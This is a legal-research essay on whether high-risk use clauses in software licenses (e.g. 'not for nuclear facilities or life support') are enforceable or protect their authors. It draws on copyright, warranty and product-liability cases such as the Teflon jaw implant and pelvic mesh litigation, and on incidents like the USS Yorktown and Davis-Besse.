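Terminating a license costs less than suing, and the hobbyist's license ends automatically, without notice, if the user breaks any of its terms. But the program keeps running unless the user deletes it or the licensor disables it remotely, which lawyers call electronic self-help. The Code of Virginia's *Limitations on electronic self-help* bars a licensor from disabling a program this way after canceling a mass-market license. For other licenses, the customer must have agreed separately to the remedy, and the licensor must give 45 days' notice. Even then, the licensor may not disable the program if it has reason to know that doing so will cause substantial harm to public health or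 safety. So the more dangerous the licensor of the reactor display says a failure would be, the harder it is to justify switching the display off.

A licensor has more remedies for copyright infringement than for breach of contract. Judge Callahan (2010) lists them in a footnote in *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment*. A copyright owner can recover its own losses plus the infringer's profits, or else statutory damages of up to $150,000 per work without proving a loss. It can also seek injunctions, seizure of infringing copies and legal fees, and it can sue downstream parties who never agreed to the license. To get any of these remedies, the licensor has to show that the nuclear user infringed its copyright as well as breached the contract.

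### Two cases on promises and conditions

Robert Jacobsen, the plaintiff in *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, managed a project that gave away a program for setting up the chips that control model trains. He accused Matthew Katzer's company of copying files from the program into a commercial product without including the authors' names, the copyright notices or a description of its changes, all of which the license required. The trial court thought this was at most a breach of contract and refused a preliminary injunction.

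The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit disagreed. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, Judge Hochberg (2008) pointed out that the license granted its rights "provided that" users met certain requirements, and that these words typically create a condition under California contract law. Copying the software without meeting those conditions could therefore infringe copyright. The court did not find that Katzer had infringed, but sent the case back for the trial court to decide whether Jacobsen was likely to win and met the other requirements for an injunction. The parties had admitted that there might be no way to calculate damages in contract, so for Jacobsen the license had practical force only if its terms were conditions. A licensor whose program is running harmlessly in a reactor would have the same difficulty calculating damages.

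*MDY v. Blizzard* had the opposite outcome. Blizzard runs the online game World of Warcraft, and MDY sold Glider, a program that plays the game's early levels automatically. Blizzard's terms required players to "agree that you will not" use such programs. Blizzard argued that players who used Glider infringed its copyright and that MDY was liable for helping them. The trial court agreed and entered a $6.5 million judgment on this and Blizzard's other claims.

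The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected the copyright argument for two reasons. First, nothing in the terms made the license depend on keeping the promise, and under Delaware law, which governed the contract, courts read an ambiguous term as a promise rather than a condition where they can. Second, breaking even a perfectly drafted condition infringes copyright only if the user's conduct involves one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying, adapting or distributing the work. Callahan gave an example from an earlier case, a license to make one copy of a book on condition that the reader skips the last ten pages. Reading those pages would break the contract but would not infringe, because copyright does not cover reading.

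Blizzard could argue that a computer copies a program into its memory whenever it runs, so every forbidden use involves copying. The court rejected this argument because it would let a software company turn "any disfavored conduct" into infringement. However, MDY remained liable for helping players get around the software that Blizzard used to detect and block Glider.

A commentary published that month, *Ninth Circuit’s Mixed Opinion in Glider/WoW Bot Case* (2010), asked how the decision could be reconciled with *Jacobsen*. The two decisions are compatible given what each license restricted. Jacobsen's conditions governed changing and distributing the files, which are rights exclusive to the copyright holder, whereas Blizzard's rule governed what players did while the game was running.

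Under these decisions, most high-risk use clauses look like promises rather than conditions of the license. The promises in Sun's developer's kit license and in its 1996 contract with Microsoft take much the same form as Blizzard's. According to Callahan, a trial court held in 2000 that another part of the Microsoft contract, the duty to keep its Java compatible, was only a promise, because Sun had not made the license depend on it. One Microsoft clause, in Law Insider's *Restricted Use*, bans high-risk use outright ("You may not use" the software where a malfunction would create a foreseeable risk of injury or death), but does not clearly make the license conditional on obeying the ban. AVEVA's clause comes closest to a limit on permission, since the customer "has no right to use (and must not use)" the software for high-risk purposes without consent.

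Even AVEVA's wording might not support a copyright claim against the engineer, because watching a reactor on a screen is not one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights. The licensor could reply that installing the program made a copy, and that its permission to copy never extended to nuclear plants. *MDY* rejected a similar argument about copies in memory, but didn't deal with a license that limits installation itself. The licensor would have a better case against an integrator, a firm that builds the program into a control system and ships it to plants, because shipping copies is distribution, which is an exclusive right. An integrator is also easier to find than one engineer.

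### Explaining the silence

The absence of suits needs explaining only where the clause contains a promise or a limit on permission.

Users may have complied, but that wouldn't show that the clause had any effect, because nuclear operators have regulators to satisfy and would avoid untested software in safety systems whatever the license said. Nobody can assume that users complied, either. ITER's control system includes Control System Studio, a set of tools for operator screens and alarms that runs on Eclipse, a Java-based platform. This is close to the invented case, but it doesn't establish a breach, because Java has long been available under an open source license with no nuclear clause. To measure compliance, someone would have to compare plants' software inventories with the licenses in force when they installed each program.

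Licensors may also not have known about breaches. Oracle began its Java audits about six years after buying Sun, and Slashdot reports a belief that it needed the time to work out audit methods and learn where customers used Java. Oracle had fees to collect, but a company without that incentive has much less reason to look for breaches, and what it found could embarrass it later if someone were hurt. Old audit questionnaires would help show whether licensors looked for excluded uses. A licensor that asked only how many computers ran its software, and never what those computers controlled, was not looking for them.

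Private settlements are harder to rule out. The Association of Corporate Counsel, an organization of in-house lawyers, wrote in a paper on software contracts that disputes between vendors and customers are typically about matters such as permitted uses. Most such disputes never reach a judgment. But a harmless breach of a free license leaves the parties very little to settle. A settlement is more plausible for a vendor like AVEVA, whose customer could end the dispute by paying for consent. Demand letters would show whether this happened.

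Vendors may have wanted to sell to customers in high-risk industries. Sun Microsystems (2005) promoted a real-time version of Java, built to respond within predictable times, for "mission-critical environments", and listed military, aerospace and industrial automation among its markets. *Sun Java RTOS selected for space surveillance radar* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2008) reported Sun's announcement that ITT had chosen the product for a radar that tracks objects in space. This shows that Sun wanted customers in dangerous industries, but the real-time version was a separate product that Sun could sell on separate terms. National Instruments likewise published *Creating High Precision Real-Time Control System for ITER Fusion Reactor Maintenance*, an account by Mattila and Saarinen of its LabVIEW software controlling machines that will move nine-ton reactor parts. The work was done at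 a test site in Finland, not at a live reactor, and it is unclear whether LabVIEW's license excluded nuclear use.

The best-supported explanation for Sun's clauses is that the company meant them as a defense. In 2002, its lawyers called the nuclear sentence in its open source license a notice. Callaway (2012), in *Java3D license anti-nuclear clause*, confirmed that Sun later removed the word "licensed" from the sentence for JavaCC, a tool for programmers. Callaway also recalled that Sun and Oracle both accepted that the clause made the license non-free and were willing to drop it from some works. A company that relied on the clause to keep its code out of reactors would be unlikely to drop it because Linux packagers complained. A commenter on LWN, a Linux news site, guessed that lawyers copy such exclusions from their clients' insurance policies, which would also explain why nobody looked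 for breaches.

This explanation fits AVEVA less well. A supplier that asks to be consulted about each deployment apparently intends to refuse some, or at least set terms, and its refusals would leave no public record.

The most useful evidence would be a case in which the licensor knew that a customer was using its software for an excluded purpose. Suppose a nuclear plant called Sun's support line about its display program, and Sun's files survive. Telling the plant to remove the program would be enforcement. Offering a support contract would suggest that Sun wanted the business, and sending a letter that repeated the disclaimer would suggest that the clause was there to protect Sun.

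## How courts treat a use exclusion after someone is hurt

Suppose an integrator builds a licensed operating system into an infusion pump, a machine that feeds drugs into a patient's vein. The license has a high-risk use clause that names life-support machines. The operating system freezes, the pump delivers too much of a drug, and the patient suffers brain damage. Up to three lawsuits could follow, and the clause would play a different role in each.

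The supplier and the integrator might sue each other over who bears the loss. The clause has the most force in this kind of suit because both companies agreed to it. If it disclaims fitness for medical use, the integrator can't claim that the operating system was unfit for a pump. If the integrator promised to avoid that use, the supplier can sue for breach. The supplier may have had to pay the patient and can try to recover that sum, whereas the licensor in the earlier example of a reactor display that ran without trouble had lost nothing.

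The patient might sue the supplier. The license does not bind the patient, who never saw it, received nothing under it and gave up no rights. The patient's claim comes from tort law, which imposes duties whether or not anyone has agreed to them. A lawyers' overview on FindLaw lists what someone suing a software provider for negligence has to prove: a duty to meet a standard of care, a breach of that duty, an injury that the breach caused, and actual damage. Under strict liability, the patient doesn't have to prove carelessness, only that a defective and unreasonably dangerous product caused the injury. A clause in someone else's license can't cancel either claim, though the supplier can offer the clause as evidence of a warning.

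The patient might also sue the integrator. The clause gives the integrator no defense, because it restricts the integrator's own conduct. The patient can use the clause as evidence that the integrator knew of a danger and went ahead.

### What a seller can disclaim

Most American sales law comes from the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model statute that states adopt with their own changes. It covers goods, and courts have often applied it to packaged software. A sale usually carries an unwritten warranty of merchantability, a promise that the goods are fit for their ordinary purposes. A warranty of fitness for a particular purpose arises when the seller has reason to know that the buyer has a special use in mind and is relying on the seller's skill to choose suitable goods.

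Section 2-316 of the code explains how a seller can disclaim these warranties. Under Minnesota Statutes' *Exclusion or Modification of Warranties*, a disclaimer of merchantability must mention merchantability and, if it is in writing, must be conspicuous. A disclaimer of fitness must be written and conspicuous. A high-risk use clause printed like every other paragraph of a long license might not be conspicuous enough. Some states are stricter. Vermont Statutes' *Exclusion or modification of warranties* makes disclaimers of either warranty unenforceable for consumer goods.

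A seller can also leave the warranty in place and limit what it must pay for a breach. Section 2-719(3) of the New York Uniform Commercial Code, *Contractual Modification or Limitation of Remedy*, lets a seller exclude consequential damages, meaning losses that follow from the breach, unless the exclusion is unconscionable, or too unfair to enforce. For personal injury from consumer goods, the exclusion is "prima facie unconscionable", so a court will presume it is unfair unless the seller shows otherwise. There is no such presumption for commercial losses. The exclusion may therefore bind a factory whose production line stops, but probably not someone burned by a faulty kitchen appliance. A hospital infusion pump falls between these cases because it can injure a person but isn't a consumer product, so a court would have to judge the exclusion's fairness without the presumption.

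Warranty law complicates the rule that a contract does not affect strangers' rights. Some states let an injured stranger enforce the seller's warranty to the buyer. South Dakota extends it to anyone who could reasonably be expected to use, consume or be affected by the goods. But in *Rynders v. E.I. Du Pont, De Nemours & Company* (1994), the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for several midwestern states, said that such a person stands "in the shoes of the buyer", and so has no warranty to enforce if the buyer accepted a valid disclaimer. The South Dakota statute also forbids sellers to "exclude or limit" this extension, but the court read that as a ban on requiring the injured person to have a contract with the seller. A disclaimer can therefore defeat a stranger's warranty claim while leaving the tort claims intact.

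British law restricts disclaimers more directly. Under the *Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977*, a business can't use a contract term or notice to exclude or restrict its liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence. The *Consumer Rights Act 2015* applies the same rule to consumer contracts and notices. For other losses from negligence, the 1977 act lets a business exclude or restrict liability only if the term is reasonable, and the business has to prove that it is. Under both acts, knowing about such a term doesn't by itself mean that a person accepted the risk. The worry that Wells and others had in 2000 about disclaiming liability for deaths was therefore justified in Britain, at least for businesses.

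A supplier might try to get around the bar by writing that it owes hospital patients no duty of care, rather than that it isn't liable to them. But section 13 of the 1977 act also covers terms that exclude or restrict the duty itself. It is less clear whether section 13 covers a plain warning such as "not designed for life support". If the supplier would have owed the patient a duty without the warning, a court could treat the warning as an attempt to remove that duty. The supplier would answer that the warning only describes the product, and that failing to make office software safe enough for a pump isn't negligent.

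The 1977 act also has gaps that matter for software. Its main protections don't apply if British law governs a contract only because the parties chose it, as when an American vendor and a German manufacturer pick English law. They also don't extend to a contract "so far as it relates to" creating or transferring a right in copyright or other intellectual property. A software license grants permission under copyright, so a supplier could argue this exception covers it. But the words "so far as" suggest the exception covers only part of a license, and a dispute about whether the program works safely has little to do with who holds which rights in it.

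### The nearest software and chart cases

One web search for a court decision interpreting a high-risk use clause found examples of such clauses but no decision, though the search did not cover case-law databases. In the closest cases, courts either ruled on other exclusions in software contracts or dealt with injuries caused by machines or information.

In England, Kingsway sued its software supplier, Red Sky, for a refund and for extra costs caused by the software's failings. Red Sky relied on a standard term that limited customers to maintenance and support if the software didn't perform as advertised. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the High Court held the term unfair under the 1977 act because the negotiations over liability had been one-sided. Nobody was hurt, but the case shows that a court may refuse to enforce a software supplier's standard exclusion even between two businesses.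 A high-risk use clause is easier to defend as reasonable because it leaves the customer's remedies for ordinary uses intact.

Industrial robots provide a case closer to the infusion pump. *When Security Paradigms Fail*, a legal survey, discusses *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation*, which a federal court in Michigan decided in September 2021. The survey uses the decision to criticize the assumption that robots can work safely close to people without further safeguards. A robot may malfunction, or its controller may have been programmed wrongly, just as a human coworker makes a mistake. A use exclusion would raise a similar problem, because a supplier that excludes dangerous settings relies on others to keep its product out of them.

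Courts have had to decide whether information can be a defective product, including in cases about aeronautical charts. In 1981 the Ninth Circuit held the chart publisher Jeppesen liable after an airliner crashed on its approach to Las Vegas. The chart showed the approach from above and from the side at different scales, which could mislead a pilot. Ten years later the same court refused to hold a publisher liable to two readers who became critically ill after using its guide to identify wild mushrooms. The court compared charts to a compass, which people use for its technical function, and suggested in passing that software that fails to produce its intended result might also be a product.

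The chart cases partly answer Behlendorf, who had suggested looking for cases about information in books. Readers who sue over an ordinary book usually lose, but software that controls a machine is more like a chart. Europe's new product liability law expressly covers software, and in America, suits over injuries from AI again raise the question of whether software counts as a product. But the chart cases don't show how a court would treat a use exclusion, because Jeppesen published its charts for pilots to fly by, whereas Sun said that Java was not for aircraft.

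### DuPont and the Teflon jaw implants

The fullest evidence on use exclusions and injuries comes from suppliers of materials. In the late 1960s, Charles Homsy, a former DuPont research engineer, invented Proplast while working on artificial body parts at Methodist Hospital in Houston. Proplast was a spongy material, made from Teflon, carbon and other ingredients, that encouraged tissue to grow into it. In 1969 Homsy founded a company called Vitek to sell Proplast implants. One of them replaced the cushioning in the joint between the skull and the lower jaw, and had a layer of slippery plastic film to protect the Proplast from wear.

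DuPont learned of the medical plans early. On March 13, 1967, it wrote to the hospital's purchasing agent that Teflon was an "industrial material" that was "not made for medical use". It cited studies in which Teflon implants had worn badly and broken up in weight-bearing joints, and said it had not done the long-term testing that medical use required. DuPont would fill the order only if the hospital took full responsibility for the consequences. The hospital signed a week later. Homsy replied separately that DuPont's account of the research was "crucially incomplete" and that newer work had solved the problems.

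DuPont then supplied the Teflon. In its letter, it had given a warning and transferred responsibility, but had not forbidden the use. In 1977 Vitek asked for help getting approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and DuPont had Homsy sign a policy statement repeating that its Teflon was for industrial purposes only. In 1983 the FDA allowed the jaw implants onto the market. By the late 1980s it was clear that the film was wearing into particles. DuPont stopped supplying Vitek in November 1989, more than 22 years after its first letter, because it was concerned about lawsuits. The FDA ordered the implants off the market in January 1991.

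Marilyn Rynders received implants in both sides of her jaw in 1985. When a surgeon removed them in 1988, they had fractured and the bone around them had eroded. Surgeons later rebuilt part of her jaw with bone from her ribs and hip. James Buhler had no symptoms after his operation in 1984, but tests in 1990 found that bone in his jaw had deteriorated too. Vitek had gone bankrupt, so Rynders and Buhler sued DuPont.

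The trial judge dismissed the plaintiffs' warranty claims, and a jury found for DuPont on negligence and strict liability. The Eighth Circuit upheld both results in 1994, applying South Dakota law. It found no warranty that Teflon was fit for implants, because Homsy had relied on his own research instead of DuPont's skill. It also found that DuPont had disclaimed any such warranty. South Dakota requires a disclaimer to be specific and openly negotiated, and Homsy's reply showed that he had read DuPont's terms, disputed the science and accepted the responsibility. A software supplier whose customer clicked "I agree" would not have a letter like this to use as evidence.

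DuPont's documents were less effective as a disclaimer of the warranty of merchantability. The court doubted that their wording met South Dakota's requirements "when personal injury is involved". The claim still failed, because that warranty covers only ordinary purposes and putting Teflon in a jaw was extraordinary. DuPont's repeated statements that Teflon was an industrial material helped establish this. A use exclusion can therefore help its author even when it fails as a disclaimer, by showing which uses are ordinary. But a software company that advertises to hospitals would find it harder to argue that medical use is extraordinary.

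Rynders and Buhler argued that the jury should have been allowed to hold DuPont liable in tort for continuing to sell Teflon while knowing how Vitek used it. The judge had instead told jurors that DuPont was negligent only if it knew or had reason to know of the danger, had no reason to think Vitek would realize it, failed to take reasonable care to inform Vitek, and thereby caused the injuries. The appeals court approved this instruction. The 1967 letter was therefore valuable evidence for DuPont, because it proved that DuPont had told its customer about the danger. The letter was also evidence that DuPont knew of the danger, but knowledge alone was not enough for liability.

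### The rule that protected DuPont without the letter

Two years later the same court, the Eighth Circuit, decided about 280 consolidated cases in *In re Temporomandibular Joint (TMJ) Implants Products Liability Litigation* (1996). DuPont won without a trial under a rule that protects suppliers of components and raw materials. If a part is safe for many uses and has no flaw of its own, its supplier isn't responsible for the dangers of a finished product that someone else designed and has no duty to warn that product's users.

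In an earlier case under this rule, a machine for cleaning pig intestines caught a worker's hand. The company that had sold the machine's builder a chain for it was not liable, because the chain itself was sound. The court treated the film in the implants the same way. DuPont, which supplied the film, could have been liable if the film was flawed, if DuPont had designed it specially for implants, or if DuPont had exercised some control over the implant's design, but none of these was true. Each implant sold for at least fifty dollars and contained only a few cents' worth of DuPont's materials, and the court thought it unreasonable to require DuPont to become an expert on every product its customers might make.

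This rule did not depend on DuPont's letter. A chain supplier doesn't have to tell machine makers that its chain is unsuitable for machines, and DuPont would have won on this ground even if it had never mentioned medicine. The letter mattered more to an alternative argument that the trial judge had accepted, that DuPont had met any duty to warn by making sure that Vitek, an expert buyer, understood the risks. The Eighth Circuit upheld the result without relying on that argument. In a still earlier implant case, however, a trial court had ruled for DuPont because of its warnings to Vitek.

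Judge Heaney dissented. He accepted the rule for suppliers that don't know what their customers are doing, because the maker of a finished product usually knows more about its dangers. But the patients had evidence that DuPont knew Vitek was using Teflon in jaw implants and that the Teflon could break up there whatever the implant's design. A chemist who had worked for DuPont for more than thirty years testified that Teflon fragments under constant contact with sharp edges. Heaney would have let a jury decide what DuPont knew and whether it had a duty to stop the sales, or at least to warn Vitek adequately.

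The 1967 letter supports Heaney's argument against DuPont. It cited studies of the same kind of failure that later injured the patients, so DuPont could hardly claim ignorance. The majority has a good reply on the duty to warn, since Vitek had read those studies too and had done years of its own research. Heaney's case is stronger on supply, because DuPont could have prevented some of the injuries by refusing to sell, even though Vitek already knew of the danger. But Heaney conceded that several other federal appeals courts had sided with the majority, and Congress gave implant suppliers statutory protection in 1998.

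The component rule may protect software suppliers less well than it protected DuPont. Teflon behaved normally in the implants but was the wrong material for the job. An operating system that freezes because of a programming error is arguably itself flawed, and under the rule a supplier can be liable for a flawed part. High-risk use clauses mainly address failures of this kind. The supplier could reply that office software sometimes freezes, and that the pump's maker chose the wrong component, as Vitek did with Teflon, because a pump needs something more reliable. This argument is plausible for an occasional crash but weak for an error that makes the program calculate the wrong dose.

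Software suppliers also tend to stay involved longer. DuPont shipped a material and had no control over how Vitek shaped it. A software company may send updates for years, and its engineers may help the integrator adapt the program to the pump. An injured patient could argue that this help amounted to control over the design, which would take the supplier outside the rule.

### The warning that Bard tried to keep quiet

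In the pelvic mesh cases, the injured people sued the companies that had ignored an exclusion. C. R. Bard sold Avaulta Plus, a mesh that surgeons implanted to support pelvic organs that had slipped out of place. A company that the courts call Phillips made pellets of polypropylene, a common plastic. Another company drew the pellets into thread, and Bard knitted the thread into mesh. In 2007 Phillips added a warning to the plastic's safety data sheet, which describes its hazards, that buyers should not use it for "permanent implantation in the human body". For temporary implants, Phillips required an agreement that expressly acknowledged the use.

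Evidence in *Cisson v. C. R. Bard, Inc.* shows that Bard knew about Phillips's warning. Judge Goodwin of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia reviewed the verdict in October 2013. A vice president at Davol, a Bard division, had written to colleagues that resin makers probably did not know about the implants and would be unlikely to want medical business because of product liability. He advised buying through a third party and added, "Please do NOT mention Davol's name." Another company, Shakespeare, stopped selling thread to Bard after learning of the warning, and still refused when Bard offered to cover all its liability. This supports Citron's point that an indemnity doesn't remove a supplier's reasons for avoiding implants.

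Donna Cisson received the mesh in May 2009. Within months she had a painful band of scar tissue, and surgeons could later remove only part of the device. In August 2013 a jury awarded her $250,000 in compensation and $1.75 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant for especially bad conduct. Georgia law, which governed the case, gives three quarters of such punitive awards to the state. Hers was the first verdict in litigation that included more than 70,000 cases against several mesh makers.

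The warning mattered most for the punitive damages. Georgia allows them when a defendant shows such a complete lack of care that a jury can presume it was indifferent to the consequences. Bard pointed out that it had tested the mesh on animals and cadavers, but a jury could still reasonably find it indifferent. As the District Court noted, Bard had not asked Phillips to explain the warning, had run no human trials before selling the mesh, and had used "subterfuge" to get plastic that Phillips would not otherwise have supplied.

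On appeal, Bard argued that the jury should never have seen the data sheet. Courts generally exclude hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it says is true. In the Fourth Circuit's *Cisson v. C. R. Bard, Inc.* (2016), Judge Gregory held that the sheet could not be used to prove that polypropylene was dangerous in the body. Phillips gave no reasons for its warning, and the court thought such disclaimers were poor evidence of scientific fact because companies write them to avoid liability. But the sheet could be used to show that Bard had received a warning, and the jury could then judge how Bard responded. Cisson needed other evidence that the plastic had degraded and hurt her, and she had called three expert witnesses on that question.

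Cisson's lawyer went beyond this limit once, telling jurors in the closing argument that they could "dismiss all the experts" because Phillips, unlike the experts, had no stake in the outcome. The appeals court found that a single remark in a ten-day trial had not changed the verdict. It also upheld the punitive award, which was seven times the compensation.

The same plastic and warning came up in the Fourth Circuit's *Campbell v. Boston Scientific Corporation* (2018). Four women had received the company's Obtryx sling, a mesh implant for urinary incontinence. A jury awarded each of them $250,000 for past harm, $3 million to $4 million for future harm, and $1 million in punitive damages. Boston Scientific settled with two of the women and lost its appeal against the other two.

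The judges again allowed the warning as evidence of what Boston Scientific knew. Judge Wilkinson compared it to a cloud, which may not bring rain but is a reason to check the forecast. Several doctors also testified that they would have used the sling differently if they had known about the warning. Boston Scientific said the women's use of the warning here went beyond *Cisson*, but the Fourth Circuit accepted the testimony as evidence that the company could have told doctors about Phillips's position while explaining why it still considered the sling safe. An integrator that disagrees with a supplier's exclusion may therefore have to tell the professionals who rely on its product about the exclusion and explain why it disagrees, not just record its reasons internally.

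These verdicts don't show how much the warning added to the damages, since Cisson's jury also heard that the mesh had badly designed arms and pores that were too small. In both trials the judge excluded evidence that the FDA had cleared the devices, because the clearance rested on their similarity to older products and showed little about safety. The supplier's warning against the use was probably more damaging because jurors weren't told that a regulator had let the devices onto the market.

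A high-risk use clause in a software license would usually be weaker evidence than Phillips's warning, which named a specific use of a specific material. Bard's emails also proved that its managers had discussed the supplier's fears. The infusion pump maker's lawyer could point out that even a supplier of PDF tools uses the same paragraph. The patient would also have to prove that someone responsible for the pump had read the license, or should have. An email between the pump's engineers discussing the clause would be far more damaging than the clause alone.

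### Foreseeable misuse

Foreseeable misuse is use that goes against a supplier's instructions but that the supplier should have expected. For example, people stand on chairs to change light bulbs, so a chair maker that plans only for sitting may be careless. In many American states, a manufacturer must reasonably account for such misuse in its designs and warnings.

Listing life-support machines in an exclusion seems to weaken the supplier's defense, because it shows that the supplier thought of someone using its software in one. But foreseeing a misuse doesn't settle what a reasonable supplier should do about it. For a general-purpose program sold cheaply to thousands of firms, a clear warning may be all that anyone can reasonably expect.

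In the jaw-implant cases, Rynders and Buhler argued that the jury should have been able to hold DuPont liable for Vitek's foreseeable misuse, but the Eighth Circuit found nothing wrong with the jury instructions. In 1996 the Eighth Circuit went further and adopted another court's view that foreseeability is "irrelevant" for the supplier of a safe component. The foreseeability argument is more likely to succeed against a company that sells a finished program directly to its users, because there is no integrator to take over the testing.

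A supplier's sales channels also affect what uses it should expect. Law Insider lists a copy of Microsoft's outright ban on high-risk use from the website of Beckhoff, which makes computers that control industrial machinery. A supplier whose software reaches customers through such a company can expect some of it to end up near moving machines. If the supplier then learns that a particular customer is using the software that way, the question becomes what it did in response.

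### Does the exclusion protect its author?

Use exclusions may protect their authors mainly by making the user's choice look worse. The mesh cases strongly support the idea that an exclusion can make the user look worse, since Phillips's warning helped turn Bard's choice of plastic into grounds for punishment. But Phillips was not a party to either appeal, and neither court decided whether the warning would have protected Phillips.

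DuPont escaped liability in the jaw-implant cases, but mostly for reasons that did not depend on Vitek looking reckless. The component rule protected DuPont regardless of how Vitek behaved. In warranty law, the letter helped DuPont by removing a promise and by showing that implants were an unusual use. Homsy looks fairly careful, since he answered the studies that DuPont cited, ran years of clinical research and obtained the FDA's permission.

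Many American states let juries divide responsibility between companies by percentage. In those states, an exclusion could reduce the supplier's share of the liability when the integrator made a bad choice. This helps the supplier less when the integrator is bankrupt, as Vitek was. The injured person then has a strong reason to argue that the supplier knew of the danger and should have stopped selling, and can use the exclusion as evidence that it knew.

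The exclusion is therefore likely to protect a supplier best when the supplier doesn't know that a customer is ignoring it. Bard's managers believed Phillips was in that position, because Bard had hidden its purchases. A supplier is more exposed to liability if it warns a customer, learns that the customer is going ahead and keeps filling the orders. DuPont did that for over two decades and still won, but the rule that protected it applies to materials without defects and might not cover a program that crashes.

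## Whether the clauses changed what buyers and suppliers did

If a high-risk use clause influences buyers, they should act differently before anyone is hurt. A pump maker that reads the clause could choose another operating system, pay more for one certified for medical devices, or add safeguards, such as a second computer that stops the pump if the first freezes. It could also conceal the use, as Bard did to get plastic for its mesh, which would change its conduct without making anyone safer.

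There is no known controlled study of these clauses. A good one would compare what similar buyers of the same program built when some had the clause and others didn't. The existing evidence is indirect, and it is much stronger for the influence of regulators and lawsuits than for that of license wording.

### General-purpose software in dangerous places

On September 21, 1997, the cruiser USS Yorktown lost propulsion for nearly three hours during maneuvers off Virginia. The ship was the test bed for a Navy program to reduce crew workloads with PCs running Windows NT, according to Route Fifty's *Smart Ship inquiry a go* (1998). A petty officer calibrating a fuel valve had typed a zero into a database. Route Fifty's *Software glitches leave Navy Smart Ship dead in the water* (1998), drawing on an admiral's memo, reports that the software then tried to divide by zero, the database overflowed,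 and the consoles and remote terminals on the ship's network crashed.

Windows NT was used here for something close to what the clause excluded. The machinery control software, from the Canadian company CAE, ran on 27 small computers and monitored the ship's propulsion, fuel and electrical systems. A failure that left a warship unable to steer away from danger would probably meet Sun's test of direct harm. But it is unknown which license terms covered the Navy's copies of NT, and the warning Microsoft passed on in those years applied only to Java.

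Navy officials blamed human error, not Windows NT, according to Route Fifty's *Navy: Calibration flaw crashed Yorktown LAN* (1998). CAE's engineers blamed an obsolete version of their own product. In Route Fifty's *Control-system designers say newer version could have prevented LAN crash* (1998), they said that the versions planned or running in foreign navies would have handled the zero without failing. Both groups had an interest in the explanation they gave, and both accounts come from press reports, not from the Navy's inquiry.

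How the Navy came to use NT matters more here than who was at fault. protein.xyz's *NT 4.0 Sinks The US Navy*, a repost credited to GCN, quotes an engineer named Redman, who thought Unix was better for controlling machinery and said NT had caused shutdowns before. Redman blamed the choice of NT on political pressure. If that is right, the engineers already knew what a license warning would have said, and the people who overruled them were unlikely to read it. The safeguards came after the failure, when the fleet trained administrators to bypass a bad data field.

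At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, the software ran near the dangerous equipment but did not control it. On January 25, 2003, the Slammer worm, a self-copying program, entered the plant's network through a flaw in SQL Server 2000, a Microsoft database program. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes the incident in *Information Notice 2003-14* (2003). The worm flooded the network with data. By 4:50 p.m. the display that summarizes the reactor's safety readings had gone down, and it stayed down for almost five hours. The plant's process computer failed soon afterwards, for just over six hours. The losses burdened the operators but did not affect the control and protection functions. CBS News reported that the reactor had also been out of service since February 2002 because workers had found a hole in the steel cap over its vessel.

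The plant's license terms for SQL Server are also unknown. As with the invented control-room display, whether a clause covered the use would depend on the clause's wording. The use still mattered, because operators rely on these two systems to follow pressure and temperature during an accident. US regulators had required safety displays of this kind after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

The worm came in through a consultant's data line, which bypassed the company's firewall. The NRC had warned plants about such connections in an order eleven months earlier, but the IT staff who handled it did not tell the plant's computer engineers, who also didn't know that Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw six months before. A paragraph in a database license would have had little chance of reaching them either. Afterwards the plant put a firewall between its own network and the corporate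 one, installed the patch and set up a process for reviewing new patches. It kept using SQL Server, and the NRC's notice does not mention the license.

The WannaCry attack of May 2017 is harder to classify. The malicious software locked files on Windows computers around the world and demanded payment. It hit hospitals badly and infected some medical devices that ran Windows. Windows might run the controls in one device and only store images in another. Device makers also often get Windows under different terms from office customers. Without these details for each machine, we can't conclude from the attack that anyone ignored a high-risk use clause.

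US regulators had long since made device makers responsible for maintaining such software. FDA's *Cybersecurity for Networked Medical Devices Containing Off-the-Shelf (OTS) Software* (2005) told manufacturers that existing quality rules applied to maintenance, including addressing security flaws in software they had bought from others. FDA's *2026 cybersecurity guidance* (2026) now calls device security "a shared responsibility" that also extends to hospitals and patients.

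### Rules that make the integrator responsible

Regulators in medicine, nuclear power and aviation require the integrator to show that software is good enough for a dangerous use, but they don't ask whether the supplier approves of that use.

The FDA (1999) told device makers that when they build in off-the-shelf software, they give up control over its development but remain responsible for the device's safety. *Off-The-Shelf Software Use in Medical Devices* (FDA, 2023) repeats that sentence. This guidance is not binding, but it describes what the agency expects to see before a device goes on sale. The manufacturer should explain what the software is, what computer it runs on, what it does in the device, how users will be kept from misconfiguring it, how the manufacturer knows it works, and how the manufacturer will track versions. It should also supply a risk assessment, test results for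 the exact version, and a list of known defects.

Where a software failure would probably kill or seriously injure someone, the FDA also expects the manufacturer to show that the supplier developed the software by suitable methods. If the manufacturer can't, and the remaining risk is unacceptable, the software may be the wrong choice for the device. A supplier that wants to keep its methods secret from customers can describe them directly to the FDA in a master file.

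A license clause could have some indirect influence here, through the regulator's questions rather than the risk that the supplier might sue. The FDA asks why the software is appropriate for the device and what its design limitations are. A pump maker whose supplier has written "not designed for life support" has to explain why it disagrees, and a maker with weak evidence might find it easier to buy different software.

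#### How an operating system got into nuclear safety displays

US nuclear rules give the clearest example of how a plant can use a product that was not made for nuclear use. Safety equipment normally has to come from a manufacturer with a nuclear quality assurance program, but a plant can use an ordinary commercial item instead after "dedication". eCFR's *§ 21.3 Definitions*, the current regulation, defines this as an acceptance process that provides reasonable assurance that the item will perform its safety function. The item then counts as equivalent to one made under a nuclear quality assurance program.

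Westinghouse, which builds reactor control systems, dedicated the QNX operating system, meaning that it qualified a commercial product for nuclear safety use. QNX is designed for machines that must respond within fixed times. *Common Qualified Platform Topical Report* (Shakun, 2021) reproduces the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's evaluation of the work.

Westinghouse first decided that QNX would run the touch screens that operators use to read safety data and technicians use for maintenance. Separate controllers would trigger automatic safety actions, such as shutting down the reactor.

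The next step in dedication is to identify the item's critical characteristics, the properties that matter for its particular job. Industry guidance divides these into physical properties, performance and dependability. How a supplier writes and tests software strongly affects its dependability.

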